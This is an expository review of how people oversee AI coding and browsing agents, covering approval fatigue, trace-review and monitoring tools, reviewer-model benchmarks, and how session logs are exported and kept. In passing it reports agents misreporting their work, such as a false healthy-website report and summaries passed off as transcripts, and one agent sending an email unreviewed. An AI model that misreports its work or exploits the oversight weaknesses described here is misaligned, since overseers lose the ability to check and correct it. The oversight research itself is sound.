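Until Catalan and colleagues add eye-tracking, as they plan to, their study is best read as a careful description of four engineers. They judged attention from an observer's notes and the engineers' answers. The engineers worked from a prompt someone else had written, with the observer in the room, and had no further use for the result.

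### What recorded sessions show

The September 2026 release of *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and everything the agent does in response. After 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

A user can object without having read any of the trace, so these objections don't necessarily show close supervision. Someone who clicks a button, sees that it still doesn't work and types "same error" has checked the result. The count also includes messages from users who changed their minds. A language model sorted the messages, and it agreed with human judges on 79% of a test set when it only had to separate objections from other messages.

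An interruption is better evidence that someone was watching. In one session, a user asked the agent to edit a README file. The agent started running installation commands instead, and the user stopped it and repeated the request. The screen must have shown enough for the user to notice the mistake.

Users often interrupted when the agent had just finished a plan. The tool call that ends Claude Code's planning mode was the last one in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it made up 0.1% of all tool calls. Claude Code waits for approval at that point, so the user has a reason and the time to read the plan.

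In the logs, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the final code and 55.9% where people wrote some of it. The agents may have done better work in the first group, or the users may have looked at it less closely.

A security scanner flagged 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 in the shared code. Users may have checked the agents' code less, but the projects could also differ in other ways. A third of all the weaknesses came from one rule about the settings for automated builds.

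About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool, and sessions in which the user abandons all of the agent's work tend to be missing from the data. A developer who read the trace, saw that the agent had misunderstood her and discarded the work might therefore not be counted. The logs also can't show how long anyone spent reading or what they understood.

### What Anthropic reports about its users

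Anthropic has data on far more sessions and published some of it in February and August 2026. The figures are the company's own, and it used the August ones to argue for a change to its product.

The February figures, as The Decoder reported them, compare new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. This may be because users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, which they could otherwise do by refusing it. That explanation is simpler than supposing that experienced users watch more closely, though they may do that too.

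Anthropic also reported that its own staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less correction, so the drop alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the action requests switched off. Together with the interruptions in SWE-chat and the behaviour of Catalan's engineers, this suggests that people read plans more carefully than individual steps. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and changing it can keep the whole run from going wrong. Some users may have rejected a plan only to add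 a detail.

People could have read every request carefully and still approved 97% of them, if nearly all the requests were safe. To tell whether people were reading, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

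Of these sources, this comes closest to a large test of whether people read a line about an agent's action. The testers had to answer before the agent could continue, so it is hard to attribute the result to a subtle danger or a line buried in a log. But they were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, people who clicked quickly could have made up more of the group that reached 50 requests, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

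The company used the result to support auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode by default, unless the user had chosen another setting. Users in auto mode see far fewer approval requests, so a command they might once have read before it ran may now appear only in the trace.

None of these sources reports how often users expand a collapsed step, open the full transcript or scroll back through a log. Cherny said that most people didn't look at Claude's thinking, but he gave no figure. A company could count how often people press Ctrl+O to open the transcript, although someone can open it and still miss the important line.

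### Good judgement or a lapse?

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the developers' rules of thumb as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite the same interviews as a sign that human oversight is getting worse. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they differ less on the facts than on whether a practical shortcut is good enough.

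A rough calculation shows when skipping the trace makes sense. Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to read the trace of a run. One run in 20 has a fault that neither the tests nor the result reveals, and reading exposes half of those faults. She would have to read 40 traces, which takes 400 minutes, to find one fault. If she could repair such a fault in an hour when it turned up later, she would do better to skip the traces and spend some of the time on tests. If the fault might delete customers' orders, she should read them. (These numbers are invented, and nobody in the interviews describes making this calculation.)

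Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people keep making this choice deliberately. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described in 1983 how, as automation takes over more of their work, operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in. They also point to "approval fatigue", Anthropic's term in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* for when people stop paying attention to what they approve. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence on fading skills comes from other uses of AI and automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

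Longer runs strengthen both arguments. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. Expecting him to read seven hours of steps would be unreasonable, but a run that long also gives the agent more chances to do something the pull requests don't show. Running several agents at once would also add to the reading. None of these studies compares how well the same person checks one run versus several.

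Researchers could distinguish good judgement from a lapse by seeing when people's checking changes:

| Situation | If people skip for good reasons | If they have stopped paying attention | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | They check more | They check about the same | Some developers say they check more |
| Unfamiliar code | They check more, or ask someone who knows it | They trust the agent | Some developers say they trust the agent |
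| The same danger, late in a session | They catch it as often as before | They catch it less often | Anthropic's testers caught it less often |
| Several runs at once | They give the riskiest run the most time | They miss more in every run | None in these studies |

So far, there is evidence both that people sensibly choose which steps to read and that they overlook steps they meant to catch. One person may well do both. A developer can decide to read only the risky steps and then, after 50 harmless ones, miss a risky one.

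Researchers would also need to know what the skipped traces contained. For each fault found after developers had accepted the work, they could search the stored logs for a line that would have revealed it. For the delivery-fee bug, they would find a list of files that omits discounts.py and would have to decide whether a reasonable person would have noticed the omission. They could then compare how long it takes to find the omission with how long it takes to write a test that uses a discount code.

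## Which displays work better than a list of steps?

Developers who skip a trace may be right to do so, because most of it isn't needed to check the result. In the 96 browser runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, a person needed 297 of the 1,177 steps, about 25%, to trace or verify the answer. A list of steps gives the other 75% as much space as the step that contains the mistake.

In 2026 researchers published several alternatives. Most have had one small test with users or none, and the tests measure different things.

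### Reopening the pages behind an answer

HANSEL, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, starts after a run ends. It uses the execution log, the user's request and the agent's answer.

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps. Each step contains what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. The software groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit.
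3. A language model, GPT-5.4, picks the visits that led to the answer, and the passages or settings on each page that the user should look at. Its instructions are to leave out blocked pages and abandoned plans.
4. The software opens each chosen page on the live website and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters.
5. It marks the chosen passages in red, on a page where the user can click and type as usual.

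For the train run, the traveller might see the booking site's results for departures after 16:00, sorted by price, with the £38 fare in red and the "Refundable fares only" box unticked. She could tick the box and see the £38 fare disappear, without reading a log or setting up the search again.

In a test of HANSEL, fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary display of the answer and its source links for the other four. With either display, they could also see the full list of steps and use a normal browser. They had five minutes per task to submit the right answer.

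| Measure | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the submitted answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answers submitted, all tasks | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Right answers submitted, when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saved is the most dependable result, and it was about the same when Zhang and colleagues included the wrong submissions. Screen recordings help explain the savings, as they show that people using the ordinary display often read the agent's steps and then repeated them in their own browser. People using HANSEL finished half of their successful checks without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 for the ordinary display.

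The difference in accuracy was four answers and was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of 28 cases. They had to find the right answer as well as judge the agent's, so some may have noticed the mistake but failed to correct it.

### When the tool misses a page

Zhang and colleagues also compared the page visits the model chose with a list that two researchers had made by hand. The model chose 227 visits, and about 182 of them were on the researchers' list (80.2% precision). The list had 211 visits, so the model found 86.3% of them (recall) and missed about 29. Those misses could affect up to 29 of the 96 runs.

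Leaving out a relevant page can hide the mistake, which is worse than making the user spend a few seconds on an unnecessary one. If HANSEL kept the train company's refund page in the train run but left out the search results, the traveller would see "full refund until departure" in red on a real page, with no sign that it applied to a different fare.

She could still open the full list of steps if she had a reason to. In the successful checks with HANSEL, people went straight to the chosen pages about 96% of the time and to the full list about 4%.

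An empty display is easier to notice. In one run, the agent, asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, logged "Answering using domain knowledge". The agent had no page to support its answer, so HANSEL would have had none to show. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a suspiciously small set of pages could also warn users on longer tasks. This works only if the user knows roughly how many pages to expect.

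The instruction to drop abandoned plans creates another kind of gap, even when the model follows it perfectly. The model selects the steps that led to the answer, so it may leave out pages that point to a different answer. In the classroom air purifier example, the head teacher most wanted to see the seven studies that found no effect. If the agent had read those studies but ignored them, they would not be among the selected steps.

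HANSEL reopens live pages, so it can't show a fare that sold out overnight, whereas a screenshot could. It also repeats clicks, which is harmless in a search but not on a payment page. The participants' tasks all involved finding information, so the study doesn't show how well this approach would work for an agent that buys or sends things.

### Taking part in each step

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* argues that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work won't be enough. Its system, Pista, is an Excel add-in that stops at each important step and waits for the user.

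The designers first tested an early version with eight people. It paused at every step and highlighted the cells the agent had changed. Participants liked the pauses, but the highlighted cells showed new values without the calculations behind them, and clicking through a large range to inspect each formula was impractical. Five of the eight were also reluctant to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later steps.

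The finished version of Pista pauses when the agent changes data or a calculation, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. She can ask a question or correct that step alone. If her correction affects later steps, Pista rebuilds them in a separate branch and keeps the originals for comparison. Before the agent starts, she can also edit a list of expected choices, such as how to treat missing values.

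When a single formula changes 500 totals in a spreadsheet, Pista shows that formula once, in what it calls a "semantic diff". An ordinary diff could list all 500 totals, all of them plausible. A user who sees that the formula takes its prices from a sheet called "Prices 2025" can tell immediately that the totals are out of date.

Sixteen people then did two 15-minute tasks, one with Pista and one with an agent that made all its changes at once and summarised them. They met 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% with the other agent. They found slightly more problems per session with Pista (2.12 versus 1.75), but that count includes problems Pista pointed out, and the paper doesn't report the difference as statistically significant.

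Participants understood more of what had happened when they used Pista. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they gave an average of 4.38 relevant points with Pista and 2.94 without it. Their corrections were also shorter with Pista, about 13 words instead of 28, because they didn't have to describe the whole task again.

People also trusted Pista more, and the paper treats this as trust based on checking its work. But one participant said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The finished spreadsheets were about equally good, so better results explain little of the extra trust.

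### During the run or after it?

Zhang and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that people usually delegate work to be rid of something tedious. They think a display that needs constant attention takes away that benefit. Pista's designers also warn that taking part could become so burdensome that "it defeats the purpose of having an agent at all".

Neither study compares showing the work as it happens with showing it afterward. For a fair comparison, Pista's study would have needed an agent that showed the same formulas in the same order after finishing, and HANSEL's would have needed a group that watched the agent work.

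Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so someone has to assess its actions while it works. But they also describe how much material a supervisor would have to follow in real time. Their objection to output review applies less to HANSEL, which reopens the pages the output is based on.

It makes sense for the user to take part when an action is hard to undo, as with the email that OpenClaw sent to a professor before anyone had seen a draft. Taking part also helps when the user has preferences she can't state until she sees the options, or when one early choice affects everything after it. For example, a wrong assumption about missing values can affect every later calculation in a spreadsheet, and the finished numbers may still look normal.

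Checking the work afterwards makes more sense when the user can reverse the result and the evidence is still available. It is also the only realistic option for an agent that works overnight. Pista's users sat through a 15-minute task with a handful of pauses. Anthropic's testers saw far more approval requests, and they became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the session went on.

Many tasks call for both. The traveller can check the search results afterwards, but she needs to see the basket before the agent pays.

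### Linking each claim to a tool call

Someone using HANSEL still has to match the red passages to the parts of the answer they support. A display could instead attach the evidence to each sentence of the final report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that ordinary records don't show which result supports which claim. They store what the system ran and perhaps which files it used. Running the steps again doesn't help, because the model may make different choices the second time.

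*TRACER* (2026) creates such links for agents that use several tools to answer a question about an image. One of its prompts gives a model the question, the correct answer and the chain of tool calls, with each call's input and output. The model writes a full response and splits it into sentences, each of which must have verifiable evidence in the chain. TRACER also labels how the evidence supports each sentence, using three types of relation.

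Here is how the train agent's report might look with links of this kind:

| Sentence in the report | Linked result |
|---|---|
| "The cheapest refundable ticket is the 18:15 at £38." | Step 6: "Saver fare, £38, no refund" |
| "The train company gives a full refund until departure." | Step 7: "Flex tickets: full refund until departure" |

The traveller would probably find the mistake at once, because the claim and the words that contradict it are side by side. But a model has to choose the link, and it could link both sentences to the refund page, much as the agent confused the two fares. TRACER's prompt avoids part of this problem by starting from an answer known to be correct. An agent in everyday use has no such answer, and a model that has to find evidence for every sentence may attach unsuitable evidence to a false one.

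Research agents often cite sources that are relevant to a sentence but don't support it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also distinguishes contradiction, where the source disagrees with the claim, and omission, where the report leaves out evidence that matters. In the table above, the first link is relevant but contradicts its sentence. No sentence mentions the £61 Flex ticket, so no link leads to it. According to the survey, reliably tracing evidence through an agent's whole run is still an unsolved problem.

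If software could label contradictions, the user wouldn't have to read every link. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. A reviewer could ask to see only unsupported or contradicted claims and go straight to that one. The labels would have to be reliable, though. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge 99 claims against agents' logs, the model found support for almost twice as many as a person did.

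Fixed rules can replace the model's judgement for some claims. *NumTrace* (2026) uses ordinary pattern-matching software to find each number in a financial agent's report and record its exact place in the document it came from. If the agent calculated the number, the record contains the formula and the source of each input. For a reported 8% growth in sales, a reader could open the two sales figures and repeat the division. NumTrace also identifies the first stage at which a number went wrong, but it needs the correct answers to do so, which makes this feature useful for testing agents but not for checking a new report.

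Claims about results are harder to link to evidence than claims about actions. A link to the command that pushed the fix is enough to support "I pushed the fix", but "The website is healthy" needs a link to a check of the right version, run after the change. In the false report of a healthy website described earlier, the agent had run a real check on the old version. A link to that check would have made the claim look better supported than it was.

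### A second model as reviewer

All eight people in Pista's first study wanted a "second pair of eyes" to raise problems they hadn't thought of. Claude Code's optional "You should know" notes are one attempt at this. A second model could in principle read every step and show the user only the few decisions that need her judgement.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test of this ability called AgentMonBench. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software projects:

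- **SpecGAP** removes several rules from a project's instructions but leaves them in the code. The reviewing model has to find behaviour that the instructions no longer mention, such as how a program scores unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to a project's code so that it no longer does what the instructions describe. The existing tests still pass. One change might make a program accept answers with a similar meaning when it should require an exact match.
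- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model has to identify the decision that the agent should have raised with the user, and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it.

Sun and colleagues ran the test on eight models, first with the original code or log and then with a reorganised version they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Software builds the graph by fixed rules, without a language model. For a log, it splits the agent's messages and tool results into numbered pieces and groups each user request with the actions and replies that followed. The reviewing model has to cite these numbers, and the software rejects any that aren't in the log, so the model can still cite the wrong evidence but can't make evidence up. HANSEL has no such safeguard, and its model sometimes presented its own reasoning as text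 from a web page.

The scores below run from 0 to 1 and show the weakest and strongest of the eight models.

| Test and what the score measures | Original material | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: finding the missing rules | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap: explaining what changed | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: identifying the decision | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

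FeedbackTrace is closest to what a user needs, and it has the lowest top score. Even with the graph, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 37% to 61% of sessions. These results may understate what the models can do, because Sun and colleagues ran them with reasoning switched off or set to low. They may also overstate it, because the models were told that every session contained a decision to find.

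For the three models that Sun and colleagues analysed by length, the average share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. The graph raised the share for the longest third by about 11 points. A reviewer that gets worse as runs get longer is poorly suited to the job, because people most need help with long runs.

In everyday use, many runs contain nothing worth raising with the user. Sun and colleagues therefore gave three of the models 50 sessions with such a decision and 50 without, and asked whether the user should hear about anything. The last column is an illustrative calculation that assumes one run in ten contains such a decision.

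| Reviewing model, with the graph | Sessions with a decision that it flagged | Sessions without one that it flagged | Share of warnings that would be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 27% |

Luna caught nearly all of the decisions because it warned about almost everything, so users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. GLM-5.3 would raise far fewer false alarms, but it would miss almost half of the decisions, and about three in four of its warnings would still be unnecessary. This test scored only yes or no, so a warning counted as justified could still name the wrong decision.

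Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review procedure for Codex and tested it on five research tasks with known pitfalls. In one, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall from 100% to 33%. With the review, it asked the user first. Codex raised the hidden problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. Each task was run only once with the review and once without. Because every task contained a problem, the test can't show how often the procedure would interrupt good work.

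### Runs that last for hours

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for users who have several agents running for hours or days. The program draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. The user can open a desk and choose between four views of the run. The first displays reasoning, messages and tool calls in different styles so that they are easier to skim. The second is a timeline of how long the agent spent on each part of the task. The third contains only the code that the agent ran, and the fourth is a detailed technical log. A programmer who wants to know why a job took six hours can start with the timeline instead of reading the log.

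Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about finished runs. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. The questions were about facts such as where the time had gone and which files the agent had produced, and the instructions told participants where to look. The study therefore shows that people found facts faster with AgentGUI when they knew what they were looking for. They weren't asked to judge whether the agent's work was right.

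AgentGUI also has a "manager", a second model that reviews an agent's work. It turns the user's task into a list of criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and the files, and judges whether each criterion is met. If it finds something missing, it sends the agent back to work. Because the manager has access to the files, it can check that a report exists, while a reviewer that reads only the conversation has to rely on the agent's statement that it wrote one.

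In a test with small models, each agent had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's records. After one review by a manager, the share of runs that finished the task rose from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the strongest. But the scoring software checked only that the files existed, not that their contents were correct. The manager also reviewed only runs that the software had already found incomplete, so it could not reject finished work by mistake. Some agents might have done as well with a fixed message telling them to check for missing files.

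### Confidence in the selection

In HANSEL and in displays with linked claims, a model decides what evidence the user sees first. It can misread a page just as the agent did, and its choice may be harder to question because it looks like the result of an inspection. HANSEL's users were much more confident than people with the ordinary display, but Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Some of their participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display of requirements and assumptions, confidence rose even when people had missed the error.

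*VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about food science, warns against giving evidence "unearned authority" by displaying it well. The tool presents evidence as something to inspect and repair. It also uses "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people before they accept a recommendation, for example by asking for their own judgement first. A booking agent could show the traveller the fare page and ask her whether the ticket is refundable before giving its own answer. She would have to look for the words "no refund", because a red highlight on the price wouldn't be enough to answer the question.

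Forcing makes people think, but it doesn't direct them to the mistake, and it would not have helped the traveller if the tool had picked the wrong page. It also takes effort. The paper on Pista cites an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such interruptions made people less likely to rely on wrong advice, but people preferred less demanding designs, even though they did worse with them. A company that chose its display by asking users which they liked could easily pick the one that helps them least.

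## Can users export and keep the record of a run?

Several of the tools and studies described so far use stored logs. HANSEL rebuilds an agent's page visits from a log, claude-devtools recovers file names from one, and benvanik's analysis of Claude's thinking used thousands of them. A person with an individual account can do the same only if the log still exists when she needs it and she can get it.

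### An answer, a conversation or a run record

"Export" can refer to files with very different contents, depending on the product. Suppose the head teacher wants a colleague to check the research on air purifiers. She could send the answer, which is the finished report as a PDF. She could send the conversation, which adds her request and the agent's other messages. Or she could send the run record, with every search, every page the software fetched and the text that came back.

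One question separates the three: could a second person establish from this file alone which pages or files the agent used?

The user couldn't tell from the PDF which pages the agent had opened. He would see 12 links, but the agent in the example had opened only 8 of those pages, and had opened 17 others that it never cited. An exported conversation would help only if it included the tool calls. Without them, he would have to rely on what the agent wrote about its sources.

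A colleague can usually use the run record to check what the agent did. In the delivery-fee example, they could search the log for "discounts.py" and see that the agent never opened it. But if the agent ran a script, the log may not name the files the script read. And if a subagent did some of the reading, the evidence may be in another file, because Claude Code keeps subagents' transcripts separately.

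### Transcripts on the user's own machine

Programmers who use terminal agents have the best access. Anthropic's guide to sessions (October 2026) explains that Claude Code by default saves each session in the user's home directory as JSONL, a text format in which every line is a separate entry. An entry may be a message, a tool call, a result or a record of a request to the model. The main thing missing is the text of the model's reasoning, in place of which McCanna found an encrypted signature.

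Most people would find JSONL unpleasant to read, but the command /export produces a plain-text version with the messages and tool outputs, which a colleague can open without special software. The JSONL file is better for programs, but Anthropic changes the file's format between versions, so a program that reads it can break after an update.

Codex keeps similar files. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one JSONL file per session, sorted into folders by date, containing the prompts, responses, tool calls and approval decisions. Vaughan thinks most developers ignore these files until something goes wrong.

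Some users don't know the log files exist. *Working With Claude Code Transcripts* gives a user's first-hand account of asking Claude to keep a transcript as it worked. Claude sometimes forgot, and sometimes wrote summaries and called them transcripts. Despite repeated questions, it didn't mention that Claude Code was already saving everything, which the user learned from a web search. A transcript written by the model has the same weakness as its final report, and asking for one is unnecessary when the software keeps a log.

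### How local records disappear

By default, Claude Code deletes most local transcripts after 30 days. In *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, tsukuboshi (2026) reports discovering this after looking for conversations more than a month old and finding none. Willison (2025), who had 379 MB of logs, called the default "nasty" and set the period to 99,999 days, about 274 years.

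A month is a short time for checking code. If a customer complains about the delivery charge six weeks after the change, the diff will still be in the project's history, but the list of files the agent read will be gone.

By default, Claude Code keeps transcripts longer for sessions that a user starts or last continues in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork. Since version 2.1.248, it has kept them indefinitely unless the user or an administrator sets a limit, according to Anthropic. A programmer who uses both the terminal and the desktop app may therefore still have last year's desktop sessions but no terminal sessions older than a month.

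OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* (June 2026) gives no age limit for Codex's records. Users can switch off the local history or cap its size, and Codex drops the oldest entries first when the history exceeds the cap. *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that users can also run a session with `--ephemeral`, which stops Codex from writing a session file. A programmer who uses that option for privacy will have no session file to check if the result looks wrong.

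Archiving a Codex session can look like deleting it. In *VS Code Codex Local Tasks Archive*, a user of Codex's editor extension reports that a task disappeared when they clicked the archive button. Other users found archived sessions in a second folder and explained how to move them back.

Software faults can also destroy records. Anthropic says version 2.1.251 of Claude Code fixed a bug that overwrote transcripts. Changing the working directory moves a session's file to another folder. If that folder already held a transcript with the same session ID, the moved file replaced it without warning. Anthropic doesn't say how many users lost records this way, and those who did might never have noticed. A backup outside Claude Code's own folders would have protected the records.

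### The copies the company keeps

Claude Code sends prompts and outputs to Anthropic even when it runs on the user's machine, so deleting the local file doesn't delete every copy. Anthropic's *Data usage* (June 2026) gives the retention period for each copy of a session on an individual plan:

| Copy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Transcript on the user's machine | 30 days by default |
| Anthropic's copy, if the user doesn't allow training on her data | 30 days |
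| Anthropic's copy, if she does | 5 years |
| Transcript she sends with the /feedback command | 5 years |
| Transcript she agrees to share after a satisfaction survey | Up to 6 months |

A user who allows training could therefore lose her copy after a month while Anthropic keeps its copy for years. She may not have expected this when she agreed to the training.

OpenAI also mixes local and cloud storage in its products. Its *ChatGPT Work and Codex* (December 2026) warns that messages and task context may go to the cloud even when the work runs on the user's computer.

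With cloud coding agents, the company holds the main record. Anthropic lets users delete individual sessions of Claude Code on the web, which permanently removes their event data. In *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a forum thread from June 2026, the user zorimo reported being able to archive old Codex cloud sessions but found no way to delete them. A second user checked the archive and saw only an "Unarchive" button. A forum responder said that a deletion policy was still under discussion and promised to raise the issue with OpenAI's engineers.

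A month later, OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* described a delete button for archived chats. OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for removal from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep the data for legal or security reasons or has already separated it from the user's account for training. The guide describes deleting chats "locally" and doesn't make clear whether the button also deletes the cloud sessions zorimo asked about.

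### What ChatGPT users can take away

People who use ChatGPT in a browser have no transcript folder to open, but they can request a copy of their account data, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* (December 2026). The copy can take up to seven days to arrive, and if it was requested from the settings, the download link expires after 24 hours. The ZIP file contains the conversations in JSON (a structured text format) and a viewer for searching them.

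OpenAI doesn't specify whether the exported conversations include tool calls, their results, screenshots or reasoning summaries. A user could test this by running a short task, requesting an export and searching it for words that appeared only on a page the agent opened, such as "Refundable fares only" in the train example. If the phrase is missing, the export contains the conversation but no record of the run.

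The export also omits scheduled tasks, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT runs these tasks at set times or when something happens in a connected app, often with nobody watching. Someone checking such a run may need the task's saved instructions and schedule, and would have to copy them separately.

An export can't restore chats that the user has already deleted, so it is safer to open the exported file before clearing the history. Users may also lose the ability to export a personal workspace once they merge it into one managed by an employer, so OpenAI advises requesting and checking a copy first.

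Research reports are easier to export but contain less. OpenAI lets users download completed reports as Markdown, Word or PDF files. TechRadar's *This new ChatGPT feature solves the most annoying thing about Deep Research* quotes OpenAI promising linked citations and sources when the PDF option arrived in May 2025. OpenAI describes the activity history as part of the report view in the app, so a colleague who receives only the download may not get it. Other companies' export options also focus on the report. Kimi's *How to save Deep Research outputs* lists PDF and Word for text reports and HTML for visual ones, and Mistral AI offers a PDF.

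Screenshots would be the most useful part of a browser agent's record, because they can show a page as it was during the run. When a user deleted a chat with the withdrawn ChatGPT agent, OpenAI removed the screenshots from its systems within 90 days, compared with 30 for an ordinary chat. OpenAI said the longer period for Operator, the agent's predecessor, was needed to combat misuse, according to AiNews' *OpenAI’s Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*.

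OpenAI explains how to clear the cookies in ChatGPT's current cloud browser, which signs the user out of websites, but gives no retention period for screenshots. *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a guide by the consultancy DataNorth, gives a retention period of 90 days after deletion for the browser's text, screenshots and session data. The old agent had the same period, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it for the current browser, so the guide may be giving the old rule.

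| Product and date of the description | Export and format | Tool calls, results, screenshots and reasoning | Default retention | What deletion removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in the terminal, June to October 2026 | Transcript (JSONL) or readable copy (plain text) | Tool calls and results; reasoning only in encrypted form, in McCanna's log | 30 days on the user's machine | The local files, at once; Anthropic's copy has its own period |
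| Codex CLI, April to July 2026 | Transcript (JSONL) | Tool calls and approvals; reasoning not specified | No age limit given | Chats deleted in the app: OpenAI's copy, within 30 days |
| ChatGPT conversations, November to December 2026 | Account export (ZIP with JSON and a viewer) | Not documented | Until the user deletes the chat | The chat, within 30 days; separately saved files can remain |
| ChatGPT deep research | Report (Markdown, Word or PDF) | Citations and sources; activity history described only in the app | Same as the chat | Same as the chat; downloaded copies remain |
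| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Not documented for screenshots | Screenshots and browsing history visible in the chat | Until the user deletes the chat | The chat and its screenshots, within 90 days |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | Not documented for screenshots | Not documented | Not documented for screenshots | Clearing browser data removes cookies and sign-ins |

Files saved separately from a chat can surprise people who delete the chat for privacy, because the files may remain. ChatGPT may store uploaded or generated files in a library, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that they stay there after the chat is deleted. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, a checkbox in the Mac app may let the user delete the saved files along with the chat, but the original file on her computer remains.

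### Keeping the session with the code

Programmers have built tools to save transcripts before the software deletes them. Zibell describes one that copies each Claude Code session into its own folder, with the raw transcript, the subagents' files, any images and a short index. The index includes a checksum, a number computed from the contents that changes if someone edits them. A transcript is ordinary text that anyone can alter, so someone who receives the file can use the checksum to detect edits, but only if they get the checksum from somewhere the sender couldn't also change it.

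The same tool has a "clean" mode that saves a more readable version without the raw transcript, so the reader depends on the tool's choice of what to keep. Another program, *codex-transcripts* by prateek, turns a Codex session into a single web page. It adapts a tool that Willison made for Claude Code. Users who convert their sessions this way should also keep the originals.

Claude Code can run a hook when a session ends, and Anthropic suggests using it to archive the transcript, so users don't have to remember to save each one.

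An archive is still hard to search if the only starting point is a faulty line of code. Version-control software can already show which commit, or saved set of changes, introduced the line. If the commit also named the session behind it, the programmer could go from the line to the commit and then to the log. For the delivery-fee bug, the record might look like this invented example:

```
Charge for delivery once after an address change

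Co-Authored-By: Claude Code
Agent-Session: 7f3a91
```

Claude Code can add a co-author line like the third one, which shows reviewers that an agent took part but not where to find the log. The fourth line would show where the log is, but adding it would take some care because one session can produce several commits and one commit can combine work from several sessions.

Claude Code's `--from-pr` option finds a session from its pull request. This helps the programmer who ran the agent, as long as the transcript still exists, but not a reviewer who has the pull request without the programmer's files.

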